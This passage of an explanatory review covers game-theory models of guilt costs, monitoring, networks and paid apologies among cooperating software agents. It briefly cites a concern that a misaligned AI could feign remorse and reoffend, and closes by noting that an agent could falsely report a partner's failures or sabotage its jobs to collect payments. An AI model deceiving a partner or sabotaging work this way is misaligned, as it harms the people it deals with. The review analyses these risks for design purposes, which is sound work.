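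Plain cooperators have no protection against plain defectors. Once cooperators have replaced the reformers, defectors earn 2 points a round from them and take over, and reformers then have to start again. With G = 0, no value of γ lets reformers beat every rival. A designer can only slow this cycle at the right point, by choosing a γ just above c.

Pereira and colleagues calculated how a population of 100 agents would divide its time between the strategies under social guilt.

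| Guilt cost γ | Plain defectors | Guilty defectors | Reformers | Both kinds of cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 14% | 15% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 30% | 0% | 67% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At γ = 0.5, guilty defectors replace reformers, plain defectors replace guilty defectors, and reformers replace plain defectors. The last step is the slowest because a single reformer gains nothing until there is another reformer to meet. It has about a 7% chance of taking over a population of plain defectors, compared with more than 35% for each of the other two steps. Pereira and colleagues write that guilty defectors dominate when γ is too small. Guilty defectors do break up the cooperation, but by the paper's own figures, plain defectors hold the population about five times as often as guilty defectors do.

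At γ = 1.1, plain cooperators lead reformers by only 0.01 points a round. A single cooperator has a 1.6% chance of taking over from the reformers, barely more than the 1% it would have if copying were random, so the population stays with reformers for long periods. Plain defectors still have a 30% share, partly because the calculation counts cooperators twice. The cooperator that is capable of guilt gives reformers a second rival identical to the plain cooperator. Removing it from the calculation raises the reformers' share to about 80%.

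The advantage disappears quickly as γ rises. At γ = 2, well inside the range from 1 to 9, the same calculation shows reformers prevailing a little under a quarter of the time and plain defectors about 70%. Pereira and colleagues report that reformers are the most frequent strategy when γ is between roughly 1 and 1.5. They put the upper end at about 5 when b is four times c, but applying the same calculation to their payoffs for that case gives a figure closer to 1.6. Either way, a designer without a fairly accurate estimate of the cost of cooperating will probably miss the useful range. Cimpeanu and colleagues also find a peak near γ = c when everyone can meet everyone, though they report a wider useful range in networks.

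Even at a good setting, reformers earn less than plain cooperators. At γ = 1.1, agents cooperate in about 64% of moves over the long run. Two reformers playing each other each earn 0.79 points a round, compared with 1 for two plain cooperators. The reformers lose 0.1 to the opening defection and 0.11 to the guilt cost.

### Tolerating some wrongs before guilt sets in

Pereira and colleagues also examine thresholds between the two extremes. With a threshold of G, the reformer defects for G + 1 rounds, takes a penalty of γ and then cooperates. A guilty defector takes the penalty again for every later defection, because each penalty lowers the count by only 1 and the next defection raises it again. If a program instead reset the count to zero after each penalty, a guilty defector could defect G more times before the next one.

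The lower limit on γ stays at c, but the upper limit falls to (Ω − G − 1)(R − P). Plain cooperators also lose more to a more tolerant reformer, because it waits longer before it reforms. Under the extended model's payoffs, a plain cooperator earns (γ − 1 − G)/10 more per round than a reformer, so it can gain an advantage only if γ is above 1 + G. The limits for encounters of 10 rounds are as follows.

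| Wrongs tolerated, G | γ below which reformers beat plain defectors | γ below which reformers beat plain cooperators | Rounds in which two reformers cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

With G = 1 and γ between 1 and 2, reformers beat all their rivals, and the weakness that caused the cycle is gone. At γ = 1.1, they dominate the population almost all the time. Agents then cooperate in about 80% of moves, up from 64% with G = 0, even though each encounter now starts with two rounds of defection. Raising G further at this γ has no benefit and delays cooperation more. Pereira and colleagues find that the best threshold is the smallest one at which reformers come close to their highest frequency. When G is too large, plain defectors take over.

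However, this improvement harms plain cooperators, because the tolerant reformer keeps them out by exploiting them for longer. A plain cooperator that meets a tolerant reformer with G = 1 averages 0.6 points a round instead of 0.8. If some owners run simple, trusting agents that do not adapt, a higher threshold makes the population more stable but leaves those owners worse off. Pereira and colleagues leave open what happens when agents with different thresholds meet.

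### Guilt that takes options away

Pereira and colleagues based their counter on an older robot design in which guilt restricts what the agent can do. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe this design as an "ethical adaptor" for armed military robots. They built and ran it only in simulation. It represents guilt as the value of a single variable.

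The variable rises when people criticise the robot's conduct or when the robot finds fault with its own. After each use of a weapon, the robot compares the unintended damage with the estimate it made beforehand. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, the robot adds

a(β − θ)

to its guilt, where β measures how serious the harm was, θ is a threshold set for that robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To calculate β, the robot gives each type of harm a weight. In the simulation, each civilian death has a weight of 1, each step by which civilian deaths exceed what the mission was allowed to risk has a weight of 50, and each such step in damage to buildings has a weight of 25. A single casualty on the robot's own side brings guilt straight to the maximum.

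In one simulated mission, a robot helicopter bombs a target, expecting no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With a = 0.75 and no deduction for the threshold, guilt rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, on a scale with a maximum of 100. This disables the bombs, which have the lowest guilt threshold because they are the most destructive. Guilt never falls during a mission. The robot attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it expected. Guilt reaches the maximum, and every weapon shuts off until a review after the mission, unless an operator overrides the lock. The robot can still do reconnaissance.

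An agent that has lost an option cannot use it, so this design has no counterpart to the guilty defector, which accepts the penalty γ and keeps defecting. In the overnight exchange, a similar rule could block an agent that had failed its partner too often from submitting its own jobs until someone had reviewed the failures. The designer would not have to guess a value of γ close to c, but would need control over what the agent can do. That is realistic for a robot with a single owner and much less so for agents whose owners can remove the restriction when it costs them money. Arkin and colleagues do not test whether the rule would survive among competitors.

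Their trigger also differs from a count of defections because it depends on how much harm occurred and how far it exceeded the forecast. An accident that destroys a week of the partner's work could then produce more guilt than one that delays a small job. The drawback is that a robot that overestimates damage in advance will rarely find the result worse than expected, although a high estimate may also stop it from firing. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so the simulation shows that the mechanism runs as designed, but not how to set it.

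### Reform without accidents

The evidence for social guilt comes from a model with no errors. Reformers begin every encounter by defecting on purpose, and Pereira and colleagues contrast this with the guilt-prone agents of Rosenstock and O'Connor, which do not start by defecting. The model therefore represents an agent that gives up bad conduct, and it provides little evidence about one that intends to cooperate but defects by mistake. If a reformer did defect by accident later, it would lose γ from its payoff and carry on, and the other reformer would not retaliate, so there would be no feud for guilt to prevent.

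None of the agents punishes a partner that shows guilt and then defects again. This matters because, without errors, adding tit-for-tat to the same 10-round game displaces reformers at any positive guilt cost. Against a reformer, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round while the reformer defects, retaliates in the second while the reformer cooperates, and cooperates from the third round on. It averages 0.9 points a round, more than the 0.9 − γ/10 that reformers earn from each other or from tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat agents earn 1. Reformers still have the advantage that they can enter a population of defectors without loss, while a lone tit-for-tat agent loses 0.1 points a round there.

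The model also assumes that every agent that shows guilt loses points for it. Even the guilty defector, which is insincere in that it does not reform, loses γ points each time. An agent that could send the same signal without the loss would earn 1.8 points a round from reformers, and raising γ would only reduce the honest agents' payoffs.

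## Choosing who meets whom and paying for attention to others' guilt

Social guilt works only if an agent can tell whether its partner shows guilt too. Pereira and colleagues let their agents see this without losing any payoff. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) make agents give up some payoff to see it. They also place agents in networks where each deals only with its neighbours.

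### What the monitoring cost covers

In the overnight exchange of computing time, agent B cannot tell from a failed job whether A has penalised itself. B would have to read A's penalty log or pay someone to audit it, and publish its own log so that A could do the same. The monitoring cost, s, represents this effort. Non-social guilt requires no such monitoring, because an agent that feels guilty after every defection only needs to know its own actions.

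The model has six strategies: the plain cooperator, the plain defector, and social and non-social versions of the guilty defector and the reformer. Every guilty agent reacts to its first wrong. The table shows the average points per round that the agent in the left-hand column earns in a 10-round encounter with b = 2 and c = 1. It leaves out the guilty defectors because a guilt cost above c limits their success.

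| Agent | Against plain cooperator | Against plain defector | Against non-social reformer | Against social reformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Plain defector | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Non-social reformer | 1.1 − γ/10 | −0.9 − γ/10 | 0.9 − γ/10 | 0.9 − γ/10 |
| Social reformer | 1.1 − (γ + s)/10 | −s | 0.9 − (γ + s)/10 | 0.9 − (γ + s)/10 |

A social reformer pays s once when it meets a cooperator or another reformer, because it cooperates from then on. Against a plain defector it keeps defecting and watching for guilt, so it pays s in all ten rounds.

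These payoffs follow the 2023 preprint by Cimpeanu and colleagues. The journal version, published in July 2025, has the same conditions and simulation settings, but its payoff table also subtracts s from the payoffs of non-social reformers. That contradicts the definition of non-social guilt and the study's own conditions, so the preprint's table is the better starting point for rebuilding the model.

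### How much monitoring the mechanism can bear

Over ten rounds, a social reformer earns 9 − γ − s from another social reformer and loses 10s to a plain defector. The defector earns nothing from either. Social reformers are therefore risk-dominant over plain defectors if γ + 11s is below 9. For an encounter of Ω rounds, the condition is

γ + (Ω + 1)s < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

The table shows the resulting upper limits on γ for 10 rounds and c = 1.

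| Monitoring cost s | Upper limit on γ when b = 2 | Upper limit on γ when b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| 1 | no γ works | 16 |

Each unit of s uses up eleven times as much of this margin as a unit of γ. Longer encounters don't help much, because a social reformer keeps losing s for as long as it faces the defector. With b = 2, s has to stay below 0.82 in a 10-round encounter and below 0.98 in a 100-round one, even if γ is zero. s can never reach b − c, however long the encounter is.

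A designer could avoid most of this loss of payoff by having the agent check each partner once and remember the result. For ten rounds, the condition would then be γ + 2s < 9, which allows any γ below 7 even when s = 1. Cimpeanu and colleagues do not model this option.

Risk dominance is also a weaker guarantee than the table suggests, because both takeovers it compares may be extremely unlikely. When s is above zero, a lone social reformer among defectors loses points, so its strategy has to spread by luck until there are enough reformers to meet each other. The table below applies the study's formulas to a population of 100 in which everyone can meet everyone, with γ = 1.5 and b = 2.

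| Monitoring cost s | Share at which social reformers start to earn more than defectors | Chance that one social reformer takes over from defectors | Time the population consists of social reformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as soon as there are two | about 7% | about half |
| 0.1 | 12% | about 2% | about a quarter |
| 0.5 | 42% | about 1 in a million | almost none |

At s = 0.5, γ = 1.5 is well below the limit of 3.5, yet the population consists of plain defectors practically all the time. Social guilt could survive there only if a designer introduced it in at least 42% of the agents at once. Checking each partner only once would lower that share to about 7%.

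### Free-riding on other agents' vigilance

Monitoring gives agents a new way to free-ride. Among social reformers, a non-social reformer receives the same cooperation without giving up s, so it earns s/10 more per round and its strategy tends to spread. Once non-social reformers replace the social ones, plain defectors can exploit them and take over. If γ and s are low enough, social reformers can eventually displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

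Cimpeanu and colleagues find that this cycle keeps non-social guilt from becoming established when everyone can meet everyone. Social guilt can become established if s is small.

Plain cooperators are a bigger threat to social reformers than the free-riders are whenever γ is above c. They earn (γ + s − c)/10 more per round than social reformers, partly because they don't monitor. At γ = 1.5 and s = 0.1, that advantage is 0.06 points, compared with 0.01 for the free-riding non-social reformers. If monitoring took no points, only the free-riders' advantage would disappear.

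### When agents meet only their neighbours

All of these calculations assume that any agent can meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulate two kinds of network in which agents play against and copy only their neighbours. The first is a square lattice of 30 × 30 agents, each with four neighbours. Its opposite edges join, so no agent is on a border.

The second is a scale-free network of 1,000 agents, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. The network grows one agent at a time, and newcomers are more likely to link to agents that already have many links. Agents have four neighbours on average, as on the lattice.

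At the start of each run, every agent receives one of the six strategies at random, with equal probability. In each step, agents play 10-round encounters with all their neighbours, add up their payoffs and may then copy a neighbour. Each run lasts 1 million steps, and the results are averages over the last 100,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the lattice 30 times for each combination of costs. They also generated ten scale-free networks and ran each 20 times, for a total of 200 runs per combination.

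| Who can meet | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | social reformers do well only if s is small and γ is near 1 | the same pattern, with more cooperation |
| Neighbours on a lattice | social reformers dominate at s = 0 and 0.1 when γ is between about 1 and 8; plain cooperators sometimes emerge | plain cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs, and social reformers when γ is high |
| Neighbours in a scale-free network | much like the lattice, with slightly less cooperation at s = 0.5 | non-social reformers are common at all the costs tested, and there is more cooperation than on the lattice |

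Non-social reformers also survive on the lattice, in smaller numbers, when s is 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and γ is in the middle of its range. This matters to a designer because non-social guilt needs no access to other agents' logs and is therefore easier to build.

On the lattice at b = 4, social reformers dominate when γ is high, even though a higher γ increases a plain cooperator's payoff advantage over them. Cimpeanu and colleagues do not explain this. A possible reason is that defectors eliminate most of the plain cooperators early in such runs, before the social reformers have removed the defectors.

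### How clusters protect guilty agents

Copying a neighbour puts two agents with the same strategy side by side, so strategies form clusters. Suppose a straight border on the lattice separates non-social reformers from plain defectors. Each agent at the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one of the other. With γ = 1, their total scores are as follows.

| Agent at the border | b = 2 | b = 4 |
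|---|---|---|
| Non-social reformer | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Plain defector | 1.8 | 3.6 |

When b = 2, the defector scores more and the border tends to move into the reformers' territory. When b = 4, three cooperative neighbours more than make up for one that exploits, and the border tends to move the other way. This fits the finding that non-social guilt does best when cooperation is very valuable.

The protection is incomplete, because a defector that appears in the middle of the cluster has four reformers to exploit. It scores 14.4 when b = 4, so its neighbours are likely to copy it. But the original defector can no longer exploit a neighbour that has become a defector, so its score falls each time one copies it.

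Social reformers need less protection, because a plain defector gains nothing from them even when they surround it. Their cluster only has to make up for the payoff its members lose by monitoring. With b = 2, γ = 1.5 and s = 0.5, a square of four social reformers surrounded by defectors is large enough to do this. Each member earns 0.7 from each of its two fellow reformers and loses 0.5 with each of its two defecting neighbors, for a total of 0.4, while the defectors around them earn nothing. If everyone could meet everyone, about 42 of 100 agents would have to be social reformers before they did better than defectors.

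The random start also makes it easier for clusters to form. One in six agents begins as a social reformer, so about half of the social reformers on the lattice start next to another one. The simulations therefore show whether guilt can spread once it is fairly common, but give little evidence about whether a few guilty agents could spread through an established network of defectors.

In scale-free networks, hubs strengthen the effect because agents compare total scores. A non-social reformer with 40 partners, 30 of them reformers and 10 defectors, scores 68 when b = 4 and γ = 1. A defector with four partners scores at most 14.4, so if it compares its score with the hub's, it will almost certainly copy the hub. If agents instead compared average earnings per partner, the hub would score only 1.7 and a defector surrounded by reformers would score 3.6. The advantage of guilt in scale-free networks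 may therefore depend on whether owners judge software by its total earnings or its earnings per exchange.

To illustrate clustering, Cimpeanu and colleagues measured which strategies surround each type of agent. Where possible, they chose typical runs that ended in a mixture of strategies, so the measurements show how guilty agents coexist with others but not how often.

### What guilt adds to the network

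Networks can sustain some cooperation without guilt, because plain cooperators form clusters too. In their scale-free results, Cimpeanu and colleagues mark, where relevant, the level of cooperation that the network alone produces. Only cooperation above that level is evidence that guilt helps.

The lattice results have no such baseline. When b = 4, plain cooperators dominate over a wide range of costs, so most of the cooperating agents never feel guilt. The cooperators may have prevailed because of the lattice alone, or because social reformers first eliminated the defectors. Runs with only plain cooperators and plain defectors would distinguish these explanations. The lattice provides better evidence that guilt helps when b = 2 and s is 0 or 0.1, since social reformers themselves then dominate.

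The accompanying data set, *Evolutionary advantage of guilt* by Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, includes scale-free runs with only social guilt and runs with only non-social guilt. Comparing them can show what each kind contributes without the other. The data set also includes the code, so other researchers could add the missing baseline.

Agents can cooperate often and still earn little. Two social reformers cooperate in nine rounds out of ten whatever γ is, but with b = 2 and s = 0 they earn 0.75 points a round at γ = 1.5 and 0.1 at γ = 8. Social reformers dominate the lattice at both values, but at γ = 8 guilt costs cancel nearly all of their gains from cooperating. A designer working with a fixed network should therefore keep γ close to c, even though a much higher value would also keep defectors out.

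### Objections from outside the study

In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study, points out that simulations contain many assumptions and that a single simulation cannot support strong conclusions. She credits the study with exploring where guilt can and cannot be sustained.

Cimpeanu and colleagues can answer part of this objection. They derived their conditions mathematically, varied both costs and the benefit of cooperation, used three population structures and released their code. But encounters always last ten rounds and the main results use a single strength of imitation, so the study doesn't show how much the results depend on those choices. They also suggest that their analysis can guide how designers distribute guilt-capable agents across a network, but the simulations assign strategies to positions at random, so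 they don't test whether placing these agents at the hubs, for example, works better than scattering them.

Rosenstock also questions what, apart from money, would count as a verifiable cost for an AI system. She notes that it is "basically free" for a present-day chatbot to apologise, and that a misaligned AI whose inner workings nobody can inspect might feign remorse and then offend again. The model cannot test this possibility, because every strategy that shows guilt incurs γ. Theodor Cimpeanu told Science News that an agent may be easier to trust if it seems to think the way you do, but the simulations include no humans and so don't test this claim about human trust.

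The model also leaves out errors, as Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge. Rosenstock and O'Connor's model includes errors and fake apologies, but not the cost of monitoring or the effect of networks.

Errors in reading guilt could be especially damaging here. Suppose that two social reformers both defect in the first round, as their rule requires, and A fails to notice B's guilt. A then shows no guilt, which gives B no reason to reform, and both keep defecting until a later check corrects the mistake. If A checks each partner only once to avoid losing s repeatedly, the mistake lasts for the whole encounter. If A instead mistakenly sees guilt in a plain defector, it loses γ and cooperates with an exploiter. The study assumes that an agent that gives up s gets perfect information, but a designer would probably have to choose between a check with a low s that is often wrong and one with a high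 s that is usually right.

### Fixed partners and open markets

The lattice is a reasonable model for agents whose partners change rarely, such as controllers that share power between neighbouring buildings, robots that work in adjoining parts of a warehouse, or the two agents in the overnight exchange. Each agent can spread the effort of learning about its few partners over many exchanges. A scale-free network is closer to a system in which a few large service providers deal with most of the smaller agents.

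Even in these systems, strategies may not spread as they do in the model, where agents copy only the partners they deal with. Developers often update software for all their customers at once. Such an update can change the strategy of every agent in a network of fixed partners, and clusters of guilty agents offer no protection if the update removes guilt. Before relying on the lattice results, a designer should find out who can change the agents' rules as well as who deals with whom.

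Markets where software agents buy and sell services from strangers are closer to the population in which everyone can meet everyone. They can be even less favourable than the model, because two agents may deal with each other only once or twice. With b = 2, c = 1 and two rounds, the guilt cost γ would have to be above 1 to keep out guilty defectors and below 1 to compete with plain defectors, so no value works even if monitoring is free. With three rounds, a narrow range of γ works, provided s is below about 0.22.

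Kessinger, Plotkin and colleagues (2026) observe that people often decide how to treat friends based on what they have seen them do, and how to treat strangers based on public reputation. In a market, a shared record of which agents have taken a loss after doing wrong could likewise save each agent from investigating every stranger, which would lower s. The record would have to show actual losses, because a list of apologies would be as easy to fake as the apologies themselves.

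## Setting the price of an apology

Unlike the guilt cost γ, an apology can include a payment to the victim, and the designer has to choose the size of that payment, k. If k is too low, defectors can treat it as a fee for exploiting others. If k is too high, an honest agent that makes a mistake may do better to let the relationship end than to apologize.

### The first models

In *The evolution of punishment and apology*, Okamoto and Matsumura (2000) added a punishment signal and an apology signal to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which agents could give immediately after a defection. They proved that a strategy using both signals is evolutionarily stable under certain conditions. In their simulations, it could dominate the population when punishers lost little of their payoff, when punished agents lost a lot, or when apologisers lost a lot. The size of the apologiser's loss had the clearest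 effect.

*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) combines apology with a prior agreement. The apologiser first asks its partner to commit to cooperating, and loses ε to set up the agreement. If the partner rejects it, the two do not play. If either agent later defects, it must apologise by giving the victim k. An agent that refuses to apologise must give a larger compensation, δ, and the relationship ends.

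The table shows the share of time a population of 100 agents spends using each strategy when b = 2, c = 1, k = 2 and w = 0.9, with errors in 5% of moves. The set-up cost of an agreement is 1 and the compensation is 2.5.

| Strategy | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates and apologises for errors | 75% | 23% |
| Defects and never apologises, but accepts apologies | 6% | 48% |
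| Defects and apologises every time | 5% | 8% |
| Plain defector | 10% | 18% |
| Other cooperators | 4% | 2% |

Agreements mainly keep out defectors that never apologise, because without δ they lose nothing by refusing to apologise. Han and colleagues calculate that apology without agreements can be risk-dominant over these defectors only if b is more than six times c. At that ratio, tit-for-tat already sustains cooperation easily.

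The comparison probably exaggerates the need for agreements. A defector that never apologises plays about one round before its partner leaves, and the payoff formulas divide its winnings by fewer than two rounds instead of the ten it could have played. This is appropriate for a market where the defector finds a new partner to exploit at once. If it has to sit out the remaining rounds, it earns 2 points from the encounter, while two apologisers earn about 10 each.

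Han and colleagues also let their apologiser compete with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The apologiser was the most common strategy at a range of error rates, and defectors took over when it was removed. The competition did not include contrite tit-for-tat, the strongest rule for repairing errors without messages.

### Retaliation after a broken agreement

Agents in the real world may keep interacting after an agreement fails. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) therefore gives each agent a separate rule for playing without an agreement. The paper uses γ for the apology payment, which is k here, α for the error rate e, and ω for w.

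An agent in this model can propose agreements, only accept them, or refuse them. Within an agreement, it intends either to cooperate or to defect. Outside one, it always cooperates, always defects, plays tit-for-tat, or plays the reverse of tit-for-tat. These options make 20 strategies. Two proposers share the set-up cost, but a proposer pays all of it when its partner only accepts. In the main results, b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.9, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

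At first, agents cannot apologise, so a single defection ends the agreement. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues compared four scenarios, which differ in whether agents keep playing after a partner refuses an agreement and after an agreement breaks. The population shares below are for an error rate of 0.1 and are summed from their full list of strategies.

| After a refusal | After a breach | Proposers that intend to cooperate | Plain defectors |
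|---|---|---|---|
| play on | play on | 50% | 11% |
| stop | play on | 44% | 6% |
| play on | stop | 18% | 26% |
| stop | stop | 11% | 20% |

Proposers do much better if they keep playing after a breach, and the most successful proposers then defect in every remaining round. In the best scenario, where agents always keep playing, the level of cooperation is about 0.6 and defection about 0.4. Cooperation falls as errors become more frequent.

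Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this behaviour revenge, but the agent that broke the agreement defects from then on just as the victim does. Part of the behaviour's success may also come from exploitation, since continued defection earns a profit from any partner that still cooperates, whereas walking away earns nothing.

### What a paid apology adds when errors are frequent

In the second version of the model, an agent can continue the agreement after defecting by paying the victim k, and the victim then always forgives. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues find that, at an error rate of about 0.1, these payments greatly increase cooperation if k is above c. If k is below c, they reduce cooperation, even in the scenario that previously worked best.

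The possible gain depends on how long agreements last. The table shows the expected payoff for each of two identical proposers, minus its share of the set-up cost, in an encounter that lasts 10 rounds on average.

| Errors per move | Rounds that retaliators' agreement lasts | Points for each retaliator | Points for each apologiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
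| 1 in 10 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 |

When 1 move in 10 is an error, two retaliators cooperate in about 40% of their moves and two apologisers in 90%. When errors are very rare, there is little lost cooperation for an apology to restore.

The value of k does not affect the last column because the two apologisers make the same number of mistakes on average, so their payments cancel out. If the k points went to nobody, each agent would lose about one payment per encounter at the highest error rate. With k = 2, its total would fall from 8.9 to 6.9.

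These gains are relative to a harsh alternative in which one accident ends cooperation for good. Outside an agreement, agents cannot use generous or contrite tit-for-tat. The results therefore show that paying for a mistake is better than ending the relationship over it, but they don't show that paying is better than the message-free repairs described earlier.

### Why the payment must exceed the cost of cooperating

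Suppose that no errors occur and every agent apologises after defecting. An apologising defector then exploits its partner in every round and pays for an apology each time. The payoffs per round, excluding the set-up cost, are as follows.

| Agent | Against a cooperator | Against an apologising defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b − c | k − c |
| Apologising defector | b − k | 0 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields b − c, while defecting and apologising yields b − k. Against an apologising defector, cooperating yields k − c, while defecting and apologising yields 0 because the two payments of k cancel. In both cases, cooperating yields more exactly when k is greater than c.

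With b = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.5, a defector earns 1.5 from a cooperator, more than the 1 that another cooperator would earn. With k = 1.5, the defector earns only 0.5. The apology payment k, like the guilt cost γ, must therefore exceed c, the amount an agent saves by defecting. The same threshold would apply if the payment went to nobody, because against an apologising defector, a cooperator would then earn −c and another apologising defector would earn −k.

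Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' list of payoffs has a sign error that anyone rebuilding the model should correct. They add k to the payoff of a defecting proposer that meets a cooperative one, but they should subtract it. Only the corrected payoff gives the limit they report.

The limit is slightly stricter against defectors that accept agreements but never propose them. Such a defector never loses ε, while a cooperative proposer loses ε/2 when it meets another proposer and all of ε when it meets the defector. The proposer is risk-dominant if

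(b − c − ε/2) + (k − c − ε) > (b − k) + 0,

which simplifies to k > c + 3ε/4. With ε = 0.25, k has to be above about 1.19.

This formula treats the encounter as a single round. Han and colleagues spread the set-up cost over all the rounds and also allow for errors, which gives

k > c + 3ε(1 − w)/(4(1 − 2e)).

With w = 0.9 and the same ε, the limit is only about 1.02, so the set-up cost hardly affects the price in a long relationship. In a short relationship, a designer could make both sides share ε regardless of who proposes, which reduces the extra amount in the single-round formula from 3ε/4 to ε/4.

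When the apology payment k is too small, the main danger comes from agents that accept agreements but never propose them. In the 2015 model, defecting proposers and defecting acceptors both profit when k is below c, but the method assumes that one strategy always eventually takes over the whole population. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* and simulated populations of 1,000 agents in which strategies could coexist. When k was about c or lower, the defecting acceptors took over. At higher values of k, acceptors still made cooperative proposers less successful, even when acceptors were rare.

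When apologies are free (k = 0), every defector can apologise, so an apology gives the victim no information about the sender. A victim that accepts all apologies forgives everyone, and one that accepts a fixed share forgives at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues tested random forgiveness within agreements. When agents always played on and b was at least about three times c, forgiving more often helped, at least up to a probability of about 0.7. At lower ratios, forgiving more often made forgivers less successful. An apology that is hard to fake can be informative without a payment, but this model doesn't include such apologies.

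### How high the price can go

Cooperative apologisers are most common when k is between c and δ, according to Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues. In the scenario where agents always play on, with an error rate of 0.1, they remain the leading strategy until k reaches about 7, above which retaliation becomes the better choice again. The upper limit is higher in the other three scenarios.

Payments between apologisers cancel out, but k still has an upper limit because a culprit can refuse to pay it after an accident. The culprit then pays the compensation δ = 4 instead, and both agents defect from then on. With b = 2, c = 1 and e = 0.1, this defection lowers the culprit's expected earnings by 0.8 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, or 7.2 points in total. Refusing therefore loses it 4 + 7.2 = 11.2 points, so among apologisers, paying k is worthwhile as long as k is below 11.2.

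Saving the agreement is worth less among retaliators, because the partner's next mistake will end it anyway, and the same calculation then gives a limit of about 6.4. Below 6.4, apologisers earn more than retaliators whichever strategy is common. Between 6.4 and 11.2, each strategy can resist a few agents that use the other. The reported limit of 7 is near the lower end of this range, and other strategies in the population also affect it.

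Keeping k below δ gives apologisers another advantage when they deal with retaliators, because an apologiser pays k for its own mistakes and receives δ for its partner's. If k is above δ, the retaliator has the advantage instead. Lenaerts, Han and colleagues, in *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*, therefore put the best price slightly above the cost of cooperating and well below the compensation.

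This leaves more room for misjudgement than the guilt cost did in a population where everyone can meet everyone. A reformer loses γ in every encounter, while an apologiser pays only after making a mistake and receives a similar amount when its partner makes one.

The limits also hold when other assumptions change. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found the same pattern when they made imitation 100 times weaker or 10 times stronger. Random errors in the decisions to apologise and forgive made no qualitative difference. Longer encounters generally helped apologisers when agents kept playing after a breach. But apologisers did worse once encounters became long enough if a breach ended the game and errors were frequent.

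### Letting agents set their own terms

A designer who controls only some of the agents cannot impose one price on everyone. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore also let each strategy specify how much it pays when it apologises and the smallest payment it accepts. They included only agents that defect outside agreements, since those had done best before. The successful agents paid amounts in the range that had worked when everyone used the same k. As errors became more frequent, the population settled more clearly on particular payments and thresholds. Apology mattered less when b was only slightly above c.

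Agents that demanded more than they offered always did badly in the long run, though such a double standard can succeed at first. Suppose most agents pay 3 and accept 2 or more, while a newcomer pays 2 but demands 3. With e = 0.1 and 10 expected rounds, each agent makes one mistake on average. Before the set-up cost, the newcomer earns an average of 10 points from an encounter with one of the others, who average only 9 with each other.

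As other agents copy the newcomer, the copies will start to meet each other. Each offers 2 and demands 3, so each rejects the other's apology and the agreement ends at the first mistake. They then earn about 4 points each, no more than retaliators do. An agent with the original terms can expect 8 points when it meets a copy, so its strategy can spread again.

A simple test of a proposed rule is whether an agent following it would accept its own apology. The agent should also reject payments below c, or defectors who apologise will exploit it.

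### What artificial agents would need

Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, apply these results to software agents that act for people. They point out that if such agents simply retaliated, their users would constantly have to settle disputes, which would defeat the purpose of having the agents. A paid apology would let the agents settle most failures themselves, but it needs an explicit agreement, a reliable record of breaches and something to pay with.

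Before exchanging computing time overnight, A and B would have to agree on what counts as a failed job, how much an apology costs, and how much compensation an agent owes if it does not apologise. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) report in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* that raising the compensation beyond roughly the set-up cost plus the benefit of cooperation brings no further improvement. For A and B, that limit would be about 2.25 if the set-up cost, ε, is 0.25.

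The models assume a defector that owes δ always pays it. But the owner of a software agent could avoid paying by shutting the agent down or giving it a new identity. A deposit would solve this, because the agent would hand over the money before the first job and get it back if it kept the agreement. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) found that deposits work about as well as compensation paid afterwards when the costs are the same.

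They also examined when the proposer pays ε. If it pays before it knows whether the partner will accept, it can lose ε to agents that refuse. This risk matters greatly in one-off deals, where plain defectors can take over unless there are cooperative agents that accept agreements. It matters much less in repeated exchanges, because the proposer pays only once for many rounds.

The simulations contain execution errors but no disputes about what happened. In practice, B could falsely claim that A failed, and would gain k each time someone believed it. A and B therefore need a log that neither can alter alone.

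Even with an accurate log, an agent can have an incentive to cheat. When A fails to help, B earns k − c in that round, compared with b − c when A helps. If k is above b, B is better off when A fails, and might submit jobs that are likely to crash on A's machine. A price between c and δ can still be above b. With b = 2 and δ = 4, for example, prices of 2.5 and 3 both are.

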